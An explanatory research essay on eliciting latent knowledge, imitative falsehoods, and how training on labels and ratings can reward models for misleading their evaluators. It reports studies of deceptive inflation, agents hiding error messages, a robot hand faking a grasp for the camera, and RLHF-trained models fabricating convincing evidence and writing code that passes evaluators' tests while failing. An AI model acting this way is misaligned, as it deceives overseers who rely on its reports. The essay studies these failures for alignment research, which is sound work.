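The builder can start by having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the footage, and write the labels. People might be able to think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulated the observer would now get the label wrong. The breaker answers with a simulator that still uses human concepts but reasons more thoroughly, checking all hundred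 flaws. It fits the new labels and fails only when a stronger AI uses a trick outside human understanding, such as an unknown effect in transistors. AI could help teach people to understand more of these tricks, but gradient descent may learn some things with far less computation than any process that people could follow.

The remaining strategies accept that both reporters fit the data and add a penalty to the loss.

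**Complexity.** A penalty on long descriptions favours the translator as long as the rules for translating the predictor's concepts into human ones are shorter than a description of a person's whole picture of the world. Standard techniques that limit the size of a network's weights, or how long it trains, act roughly like such a penalty. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, the translation rules become longer than that description, and the penalty no longer favours the translator.

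**Computation.** Penalizing computing time looks better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning while the simulator has to reason from the footage for every question. The breaker replies that if the training cases require only a fixed amount of human-style reasoning, and the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking things up in the predictor could take longer than doing that reasoning. Harder cases don't automatically help, because some, such as deciphering an encrypted message that nobody can read, would be equally impossible for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues still considered this strategy more hopeful than the earlier ones, since they couldn't rule out a cleverly chosen dataset on which the translator would be reliably faster.

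The predictor computes the theft before it computes the final footage, so a reporter that relies on the footage seems suspect. The builder could penalize a reporter for all the computation leading up to the variables it reads. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged it, the predictor has computed that a person will see nothing wrong, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer at that point.

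**Answers that vary with the predictor's state.** In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a competition for further ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One group of proposals rewards reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, on the reasoning that a simulator's answer changes only when the footage does. But a simulator can get this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick among the stories that a person would find compatible with the footage. Its answers then vary for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

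A better version requires the answers to help a second AI, for instance by letting it reconstruct the predictor's state. A simple way for the reporter to cheat is then to hide information in its choice of words. If developers prevent that, the reporter might hide information in details that the footage doesn't reveal, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this harder cheat could defeat, because it wasn't clear that a reporter could carry it out efficiently.

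**Working with many predictors.** A translator works only with its own predictor. It might judge whether the diamond is present by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and with a different predictor its answers would be meaningless. A simulator works with any predictor whose footage it can find. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. The breaker's simulator escapes this penalty by first checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and answering nonsensically if it isn't. It has to store a description of the predictor to do this, but the description is short if the predictor is simple. A model of physics at the level of atoms may be simple in this sense, because a few laws govern an enormous number of variables.

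Two entrants in the competition proposed penalising any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. Alignment Research Center staff replied that the simulator's workings could be scrambled so that converting it would be as hard as building a new one.

A person could look for a simulator by comparing the reporter's answers across cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is visible, the reporter is probably a simulator. To pass such checks, a simulator would have to give answers that look consistent to a person across many inputs, which is more work than imitating one judgement at a time. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a cheating strategy would usually exist, but they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

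Christiano and colleagues still thought the problem might be soluble. They had several techniques that dealt with the simplest human simulator, and were no longer sure that they faced a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some strategy works in the worst case.

### Making the translator pay for itself

Christiano also made a proposal for models that have to predict people anyway. Such a model learns how people talk as part of learning about people, which gives the mimic an advantage, because the translator requires the model to learn separately what words mean. Christiano proposed reversing the order, so that the model learns the meanings first and uses them to fill in much of what it needs to know about people. The translator would then save at least as much complexity as it adds.

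The model has two outputs, one that translates and one that predicts what a person would say. The first stage of training sets both outputs and the part of the world model that doesn't cover how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, on condition that the two outputs agree on a set of carefully checked questions. In Christiano's example, the world model takes N = 1 trillion bits, the translating output 10,000 bits and the predicting output 1,000 bits.

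| What training has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| World model and predicting output | N + 1,000 |
| World model and translating output | N + 10,000 |
| World model and both outputs, separately | N + 11,000 |
| World model and both outputs, with agreement required | N + 1,000 |

The last row needs fewer bits because the condition rules out many possible models of people. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these models uses language as the translating output does, requiring agreement settles 10,000 bits that training would otherwise have to specify. Translation then needs as many bits as the mimic. To favour translation, Christiano would add some questions that ordinary labellers get wrong and a more careful process gets right. He hopes translation would then fit the data with fewer bits than predicting the careful process.

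Hubinger found that a bad model could exploit the same saving in bits. Once training accepts a condition, the model saves all the bits that the condition implies, but the condition need not be agreement between the outputs. It could instead be that the second half of every training input is predictable from the first half. Almost any world model that met this condition would be a good one and would already contain most of what there is to know about language. Adding the agreement condition would then save few bits, and the translator would again require extra ones. Hubinger called this probably the most fatal problem for the original version. A weaker form of the trick requires only that the world model be logically consistent. The bit count also assumes that a model can divide its contents between the two stages without using extra bits, which Hubinger had no satisfactory way to guarantee.

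He tried to repair the proposal by requiring agreement on every possible input instead of just the training set. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the condition needs an exemption for questions beyond a person's understanding. The second stage can then fill in people who understand nothing, a cheat Hubinger named "rocks for brains", so that the exemption always applies and the condition saves no bits. In a related cheat, the second stage fills in people who never let certain complicated situations arise. If nobody in the model ever chooses to live for a million years, for example, the model needn't specify what such a person would say.

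Hubinger suggested ways to patch several of these. For example, agreement might be necessary only on a list of basic facts, if developers could define the list without referring to what people understand. He also worked out a way to penalise the cheat that avoids complicated situations, though the penalty doesn't rule out severe cases. Christiano himself doubted that the scheme would work as it stood when the obstacle is a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's. Learning what words mean to people doesn't supply the map from one set of concepts to the other, and that map may be the hard part to learn.

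### Is the simulator trying to please?

All of these strategies are meant to avoid the human simulator. A reader of the SmartVault report argued that the simulator's fault is that it works out the answer from the footage itself, roughly as a person would, instead of reading it from the predictor. It needn't aim to please anybody, although its name suggests a system that tries to tell people what they want to hear. With perfect labels, "work out the answer" is at least as simple a rule as "work out what a person would answer", because the second adds a step.

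On this view, the simulator gives wrong answers about the photographed diamond because it can't do better. It was trained only on questions that people could answer, and the reasoning it learned from them doesn't extend to questions that people can't. A reporter that reasoned with its own concepts might get slightly further, but it would still miss much of what the predictor has computed. Giving the reporter a better aim would therefore not help. Developers need a reporter whose structure makes it use the predictor's computations.

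This accurately describes the simulator in the SmartVault report, but it fits Hubinger's mimic less well. The facts the mimic deduces may include both that the diamond is gone and that a person will say it is there, and its last step selects the second. Such a model can answer correctly, so what it was trained to output does matter.

A second revision casts doubt on whether translation is a safe target. The argument draws on logic, where an *interpretation* assigns each word of a language to something in a given domain. A set of sentences can be true under one interpretation and false under another. Training a translator on labels amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the teacher's answers true. Many interpretations may do so, but only one of them assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds.

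Suppose that in the training data, the diamond is on the pedestal exactly when the footage shows it there. A translator could then interpret "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a statement about the variables for that part of the picture. It would report those variables faithfully, but it would also answer "yes" when the thief puts up his photograph. More varied data would expose many such interpretations, since few things in the physical world coincide perfectly.

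A harder case is a reporter that constructs its interpretation as it goes. It predicts what the teacher would say, then finds some assignment of words to variables that makes the statement true. The writer compares this to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The comparison is loose, because the theorem allows any choice of domain, whereas the reporter can use only the variables in the predictor. But the larger the predictor is relative to the set of labelled answers, the more room for unintended interpretations. Requiring the reporter to state only what is true under its own interpretation would not exclude these interpretations.

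The proposed remedy is to have researchers who study the insides of networks label what each part of the predictor represents, then train the reporter on those labels. The researchers could follow the predictor through training and record when each concept first appeared, while it was still simple enough to understand. This would reward the reporter for using the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn any systematic misreadings in the researchers' labels.

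## What predicting human text rewards, compared with demonstrations and ratings

During pretraining, the model learns from novels, news reports, forum posts and scientific papers that people wrote for other readers. Nobody answers questions about a specific case, as the engineer who checks code and the labeller who watches the vault do, and nobody reviews the model's predictions. Much of the argument about labels still applies, because the writer's next word serves as the label, whether or not the writer was right.

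### Predicting the writer

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with the question "What happens if you break a mirror?" Suppose six in ten answers in the training text say you get seven years of bad luck, and four in ten mention broken glass. As with the engineers' verdicts on code, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. If a developer then makes the model always output its most probable answer, it will predict bad luck every time, even though four in ten writers gave the other answer.

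The text before the question shifts these probabilities, because it contains clues about who is writing. The best prediction is an average over the writers who might have produced the text so far, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next word | writer, text)

After a page of folklore, a model gives most of the probability to writers who would mention bad luck, but after a page from a textbook on glass, it gives most to writers who would not. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a model that had just promised seven years of bad luck would call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. Both answers are good predictions, because a text that asks whether a superstition is true usually goes on to deny it.

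Asking the model for the truth is an unreliable way to get it. People tend to write "tell me the truth" when they suspect a lie. If lies follow that phrase in human text more often than they follow other questions, a model that predicts this text well will also produce lies more often after it.

The human simulator in the SmartVault example imitates one kind of labeller, but a pretrained model has to predict text written by millions of people, and its answer depends on whose writing the prompt resembles.

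### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, turned the mirror question and others like it into a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood under the model's training text. Other errors come from learning that text badly, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 1241 × 123 with 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that fitted its training text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

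GPT-3's answers about the mirror followed this pattern. The smallest version's answer was only that you smash a mirror. The answer from a version with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the answer from the largest, with 175 billion, was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The largest GPT-3 model, with its best prompt, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. This standard was lenient because "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

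GPT-3 scored low partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then used what they had learned to write another 380. But they did not filter against GPT-Neo/J, whose larger versions also did worse. Larger models did better on questions that followed the same wording patterns but involved no misconception, so awkward phrasing probably doesn't explain the decline.

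TruthfulQA is now a poor measure of current models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of contamination, meaning that test material has entered training data, so a high score today could come from having learned the published answers. The 2021 results are still useful evidence about models trained mainly to predict text. Making those models larger did not by itself fix imitative falsehoods.

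### Predicting an error without making it

An influential argument from the time of GPT-4 holds that a model trained on human text can know more than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, some web pages list a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but very hard to reverse, followed by the text itself. Anyone can produce such a pair by starting with the text, but predicting the text from the hash would require reversing the hash. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports measurements that the researchers could not have predicted before they ran the experiment.

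The same argument applies to mistakes. An actress who knows a character can work out which errors he would make and perform them without being prone to them herself. A model could likewise have the right answer and still output the wrong one because the writer it is predicting would. Hubinger's mimic, which deduces both what happened and what a person would say about it, is a model of this kind.

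Critics replied that what an ideal predictor would do is little guide to what a network with limited computation will learn. A person's random slips are close to unpredictable, but predicting systematic errors may take the least computation if the network goes through the reasoning that produced them. In that case, the network might never compute the right answer and would have no latent knowledge to extract. One researcher in the discussion suggested investigating this empirically by asking a model to predict how a news story ends, then asking it to predict the step-by-step reasoning of a person trying to work out the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each method to be better in some respects.

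Even if a model has knowledge that no writer has, a prompt may not bring it out. One example, from an argument published in August 2025, is a pretrained model that has somehow worked out how to align AI systems. If a developer prompts it with "The solution to alignment is", the most likely continuation is still that nobody has found one, because that is what people write. If the developer adds that the text comes from a textbook published in 2050, the model would still predict what a present-day writer would say, because a page on today's internet that claims to come from 2050 was probably written by someone experimenting with prompts.

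On this view, better prediction at first makes a model more accurate, since people are right about most of what they write. Later improvements come increasingly from predicting people's specific mistakes. The argument is most convincing for facts that no writer knows. If some writers know a fact and others get it wrong, the outcome depends on how the model weighs them.

### Facts that many writers share

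Pretraining has an advantage over a single labeller because the errors of different writers can partly cancel out. Suppose thousands of pages mention the year a war ended, and the few that get it wrong all give different years. On Marty and colleagues' account, the correct year is worth the capacity needed to store it because it helps predict nearly all of these pages, while each wrong year would help with only one. If everyone makes the same mistake, the errors don't cancel out, and the mistake takes no more capacity to store than a fact.

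Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small networks trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. To measure which solution a network preferred, he added up the probability it gave to every wrong solution that could have appeared, an average of 12 per problem with random errors:

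share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would exaggerate the preference for truth, because a network that cannot predict which error will appear splits its probability among several wrong solutions.

With random errors, a network of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Three smaller ones scored below 50%, partly because they assigned probability to solutions that never occurred. With the single false rule, all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, but their scores rose to nearly 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. He also trained larger networks, of up to 3.08 billion parameters, on text in which the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. When the network could learn this pattern, the share of the correct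 answer fell from about 55% to about 43%.

This fits the distinction between random slips and learnable errors, although the networks still favored correct answers over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the problems were artificial. Krestnikov also made true and false answers equally common, whereas on the web the true answer to a question may be more common than any false one.

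Writers may also differ in how reliable they are, and a model can use this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences that made two claims, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill was British. With probability ρ both claims were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that recognises the first claim as false can stop expecting the second to be true. If there are very many possible answers, this lowers the average loss on the second claim by

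H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The networks first memorised the facts, then slowly developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones.

Next-token prediction can therefore reward a model for keeping track of what is true without rewarding it for stating it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that recognises the claim as false should then expect the writer to add that the Earth is flat. The experiment is also limited as evidence that the internal signal tracks truth, because "true" meant the answer that appeared most often with its subject.

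News articles showed the same clustering. About 2.1% of the events mentioned were labeled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, since an article can correctly report that an event didn't happen.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models group reliable writers into a "truthful persona", recognisable by features such as a formal style. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on correct answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The test questions were about unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned their answers from the training questions.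 Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not produce this gain.

Joshi and colleagues take this to mean that the training made Alpaca answer as a truthful writer would. Alpaca may instead have learned to say "no", which is often the right answer because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. Joshi and colleagues partly acknowledge this. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of a model that has learned to dismiss superstitions in this way and then says that nothing will happen if you stick a fork in an electrical socket. On a separate set of misconceptions, Alpaca's score rose only from 54% to 59%, which was within the margin of error.

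Their experiment with artificial arithmetic is more controlled. For each operator, a simulated writer used either the correct meaning or an incorrect one. Networks could extend a writer's truthfulness to an operator missing from that writer's training examples, but only if the data contained a group of writers who were reliable across operators.

Two other experiments attached explicit labels to sources. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports that models that learned about fictional chatbots from conflicting sources went on to give the more reliable source's answers in every condition. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) used one tag for definitions that agreed with the other training examples and another for definitions that did not. The model later learned more from new statements that carried the first tag.

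In both cases, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text, so a source that repeated a popular misconception might pass. Ordinary pretraining text also has no such tags, so language models have to rely mainly on superficial clues of style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes. It found that they had difficulty telling trustworthy sources from others. Models do respond to where a claim appears to come from. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, claims attributed to a document had more influence than claims attributed to the user, a preference that helps only when the document is right.

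### From web text to demonstrations

During fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model predicts what people write when a developer asks them for good answers. Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether this loses a safety property that predicting web text has.

Some people have argued that a pretrained model's outputs are estimates of how real text continues, and that training corrects any systematic errors in those estimates. The model might predict a liar's words in the same way that a weather model predicts a storm. If developers fine-tune it to hold polite conversations, it learns to predict a world in which people are politer than they really are, which could affect its other predictions in ways nobody can foresee.

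One of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback replied that he could not see what property was missing, since predicting demonstrators is also predicting people. To get useful work out of a model of web text, users would have to give it conditions such as "a future AI wrote this text", or ask which action leads to a given result. He thought this would be far less safe than having a model predict what people write in a laboratory.

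The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. One participant agreed that ratings are different, because they reward a model for whatever its evaluators like, including outputs that would harm those evaluators. A critic said he was worried about training that does not amount to well-calibrated prediction of human demonstrators.

Predicting web text and predicting demonstrations both reward copying the writers' predictable mistakes, so neither rewards honesty as such. Demonstrations may weaken the protection that comes from having many writers, because a few hundred people who follow the same instructions and consult the same websites are more likely to make the same mistakes than people writing across the whole web. Careful selection can still make the demonstrators' answers better on average.

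### What ratings reward

A pretrained model's probabilities reflect how often people write something. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that training on human ratings shifts those probabilities towards whatever leads to a higher reward. The best-scoring output may be one that no person has ever written. This is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. But the model can also learn to make errors that people would never make themselves and fail to notice.

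In a well-known example from 2017, people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and were supposed to reward it for grasping a ball. From their judgements, it learned to put the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. A person demonstrating the task would have had no reason to do this.

Ratings usually act through a reward model, which introduces errors of its own. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2020 when they trained a model to write summaries and varied the penalty for drifting from the original model. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some summaries from the most heavily trained models contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People could see that these summaries were bad, but answers that deceive people as well as the reward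 model are harder to correct.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the harder case mathematically. In the standard theory of learning from comparisons, a person who sees everything prefers outcome a to outcome b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(G(b) − G(a)))

where G measures how good an outcome really is. With enough comparisons, a developer can work backwards from these probabilities to the differences in G. The paper changes one assumption, so that the person sees only part of what happened. He then judges an observation by averaging over the events that might lie behind it:

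perceived value = Σ P(event | observation) × G(event)

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Training now recovers the perceived value, and the model learns to maximise that instead of G.

The paper's appendix works through a case in which an agent installs software and can discard the error messages. Suppose the installation works 60% of the time, and that a success is worth 10 and a failure 0. If the log shows every error, the person gives the agent an average value of 6, which is correct. If the agent discards the errors, the log is empty whenever the installation fails. A person who thinks that an empty log is as likely to mean success as failure will value it at 5, so the average becomes

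0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

The software works no more often than before, but training would favour the agent that hides its errors.

The main theorem compares the policy with the highest true value to the one with the highest perceived value. Unless both policies are best on both measures, switching from the first to the second must make the person overestimate the agent more, underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls an increase in overestimation that raises perceived value *deceptive inflation*. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone or have any model of the person, since training selects the behaviour that earns the reward.

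Reducing underestimation can also do harm. A child who vacuums whichever room his parents are in shows them that he is working, but he annoys them and leaves the other rooms dirty. *Overjustification* is the paper's term for an agent giving up real value to make its good work visible.

These results are purely theoretical and concern perfectly optimised policies. They assume one person with fixed preferences whose only errors come from what he cannot see, so they leave out errors from haste or lack of expertise.

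### A test with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people working under time pressure. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

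For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

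| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only cases the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

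After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, a program from the original model passed 58.3% of the reference tests, and people spotted its error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the reference tests but passed all the evaluator's tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

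Researchers who later examined the code argued that the setup left the model almost no way to earn a reward except by misleading people. In the question task, neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check an answer against it. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which the researchers estimated was too little to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the trained model nearly always picked the same letter, whichever answer that letter stood for.

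They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70% (guessing would give 50%), and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the full passage, and that the earlier fall in accuracy also depended on the model or prompt.

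Wen and colleagues responded that they withheld the passage on purpose, to represent people who have no time to read a long document. They never rewarded deception directly, and they noted that many developers also cut long texts during training.

The reanalysis did not repeat the human study or test the specialised reward model. It left the programming experiment largely untouched, but found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. It therefore does not cast doubt on the evaluators' mistakes, but the question-answering results are poor evidence about training in which the evaluator can check an answer. In the rerun, a reward model that could see the passage rewarded accuracy.

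The question task is also a weak test of whether ratings teach a model to hide what it knows, because the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a network's internal activity, and it did little better than chance on their model. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues concluded that misleading behaviour may look different inside a network when it arises unintentionally. But the detector may have failed because the model had no better answer to conceal.

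## Why this differs from overfitting

A human simulator copies its evaluators' mistakes because it has learned how people answer, and people will answer new questions in the same way. An overfitted model also fits its labels more closely than anyone wanted, but it has learned accidents of one sample, and developers have standard ways to detect and reduce *overfitting*.

### Training error, held-out error and true error

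Developers usually split their labelled examples in two. The model trains on one part, and its average loss there is the *training error*. Its average loss on the other part, which it never trains on, is the *held-out error*. A model f overfits if some other model g fits the training examples less well but does better on fresh ones:

training error of f < training error of g

held-out error of f > held-out error of g

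For example, a curve with enough bends can pass through ten scattered measurements exactly, but a straight line may predict the eleventh better.

Overfitting has three usual remedies. With more data, chance patterns in the training data tend to average out. *Regularisation* adds a penalty for complexity, so the model learns a pattern only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. *Early stopping* ends training when the error on held-out data starts to rise.

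Training error and held-out error both measure agreement with labels, whether or not the labels are right. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), therefore also keep track of the loss on fresh examples with correct labels, which is the true error:

true error = training error + (held-out error − training error) + (true error − held-out error)

Overfitting produces a gap between training error and held-out error. When a model copies learnable errors in human text, the gap is between held-out error and true error, and the usual remedies for overfitting do not address it.

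### Fifty wrong labels again

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 yes/no questions have wrong labels. If the errors are random, so that every label had a 5% chance of being wrong whatever the question, no rule based on the question can have a lower expected loss than the hedging translator's 0.20. That translator always gives the true answer the higher probability.

A large network can push its training error below 0.20 by memorising the 50 slips. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to every label it has seen, and answers each new question with the same confidence by copying the label of the most similar old one. About one in twenty of its new answers will be wrong. These mistakes are independent of the slips in the fresh labels, so the network agrees with a fresh label only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, and its held-out error is about 0.45.

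Now suppose all 50 errors are of one recognisable kind, such as code that fails only on an empty input. The table compares the memorising network with a human simulator that has learned this pattern.

| Model | Errors in the labels | Training error | Held-out error, same labellers | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising network | Random | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Human simulator | Systematic | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
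| Direct translator, hedging at 95% | Either kind | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The memorising network and the human simulator have the same training error and the same true error. A held-out test exposes the memorising network, but a developer using the same test to choose between the simulator and the translator would pick the simulator.

More data also reduces errors caused by random mistakes in the labels, but it reinforces mistakes that evaluators make consistently. Suppose a network answers each kind of question with the most common label it has seen for that kind. If labels are wrong at random 5% of the time, the network will answer wrongly 5% of the time after one example of a kind, about 0.7% of the time after three, and about six times in a million after eleven. If the engineers always misjudge code that fails on an empty input, every further example of such code increases the network's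 confidence in the wrong answer.

Marty and colleagues' message-length account explains why regularisation works against memorising. Listing which 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 196 nats but saves only about 188 nats of loss compared with hedging. The list therefore adds more length than it saves, and this stays true as the dataset grows. A systematic error needs only one rule of fixed length, and the saving grows to about 1,880 nats with 10,000 labels. A strong enough penalty could still exclude the rule, but it would also exclude a true exception that was equally rare and equally long to describe.

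No method that uses only these labels can solve the problem in general. Suppose engineers at two companies approve code that fails on an empty input. At one company the approval is an oversight, while at the other it is correct because the program will never receive an empty input. The training and held-out labels could be identical at both companies. To tell the two cases apart, developers need information from another source, such as the program's specification or a more careful engineer.

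### When errors do not depend on the input

Research on label noise, or wrong labels, makes a similar distinction. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes three common models of this noise. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true answer. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the particular example, and hard or ambiguous examples are mislabeled more often.

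Natarajan and colleagues studied class-conditional noise. Let η be the probability that the true answer is "yes" for a given input, and let η̃ be the probability that the label is "yes". If a true "yes" gets the label "no" with probability ρ₊, and a true "no" gets the label "yes" with probability ρ₋, then

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) η + ρ₋

Suppose there are two possible labels, and each is mistaken for the other at the same rate, which is below one half. Then the label more likely to be correct is also the one more likely to appear in the data. A model that learns the label probabilities perfectly will therefore still favour the right answer, even if 40% of the labels are wrong.

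Unequal error rates can make a model favor the wrong label. Suppose engineers never reject working code but approve 40% of faulty code, whatever its fault. If η is the chance that code works, the chance that an engineer approves it is η̃ = 0.6η + 0.4, which exceeds one half when η exceeds one sixth. A model that predicts the engineer's more likely label would therefore approve code with only a 17% chance of working. Natarajan and colleagues correct this by weighting the two kinds of disagreement differently. In this example, the penalty would be 0.7 for approving code that the engineer rejected and 0.3 for rejecting code that he approved. With these weights, the model again does best by giving the label that is more likely to be true. Developers need to know the error rates or tune the weight by trial, but they don't need to know which labels are wrong.

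In one of their tests, a classifier had to separate two curved clusters of points. Its accuracy was 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy fell more on small real datasets. On one called Heart, with 270 examples, the accuracy of their corrected method fell from 83% to 57% as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%.

The theory helps to explain the difference because it shows that more data can compensate for random errors. The guarantee for the corrected loss contains a term that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) and, for the simple classifiers analysed, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. At 40% noise, 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) is 5, so keeping the term as small as it would be with clean labels takes about 25 times as many examples.

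The choice of loss can matter too. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) call a method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier that is as accurate on clean data as one trained on clean labels. They found that counting mistakes is strongly noise-tolerant, that squared error tolerates only uniform noise, and that the other losses they examined are not tolerant. The equation for η̃ avoids this difficulty only if the model is flexible enough to learn the label probabilities, which is a more reasonable assumption for a large network than for a linear model.

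*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found moderate tolerance to random label errors in text classification. It trained a model called Laya on 2,818 examples. Randomly changing 40% of the labels to other options lowered Laya's held-out accuracy by 8.7 points and that of a simpler classifier based on word frequencies by 19.5 points.

Results for errors that depend on the input are less encouraging. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that earlier proofs that training finds the right classifier, including Natarajan and colleagues', covered only symmetric and class-conditional noise. *Label Noise* (2024) analyses the general case and shows that training on the labels as if they were clean is nearly the best strategy in the worst case. Without further information about the errors, no other method is guaranteed to do much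 better. The strategy can still fail, but the paper gives conditions under which it finds the right classifier.

### How people actually err

Human mistakes are partly random and partly systematic. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers to label the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. Three workers labelled each photograph. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every photograph, the vote would have been wrong at most 8.3% of the time. The difference is small, but all three workers chose the same wrong category on about 240 photographs.

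In a harder version with 100 categories, one worker labelled each photograph and about 40% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A model that could recognise these categories would lower its loss by misnaming them, and adding more workers of the same kind would probably not fix this.

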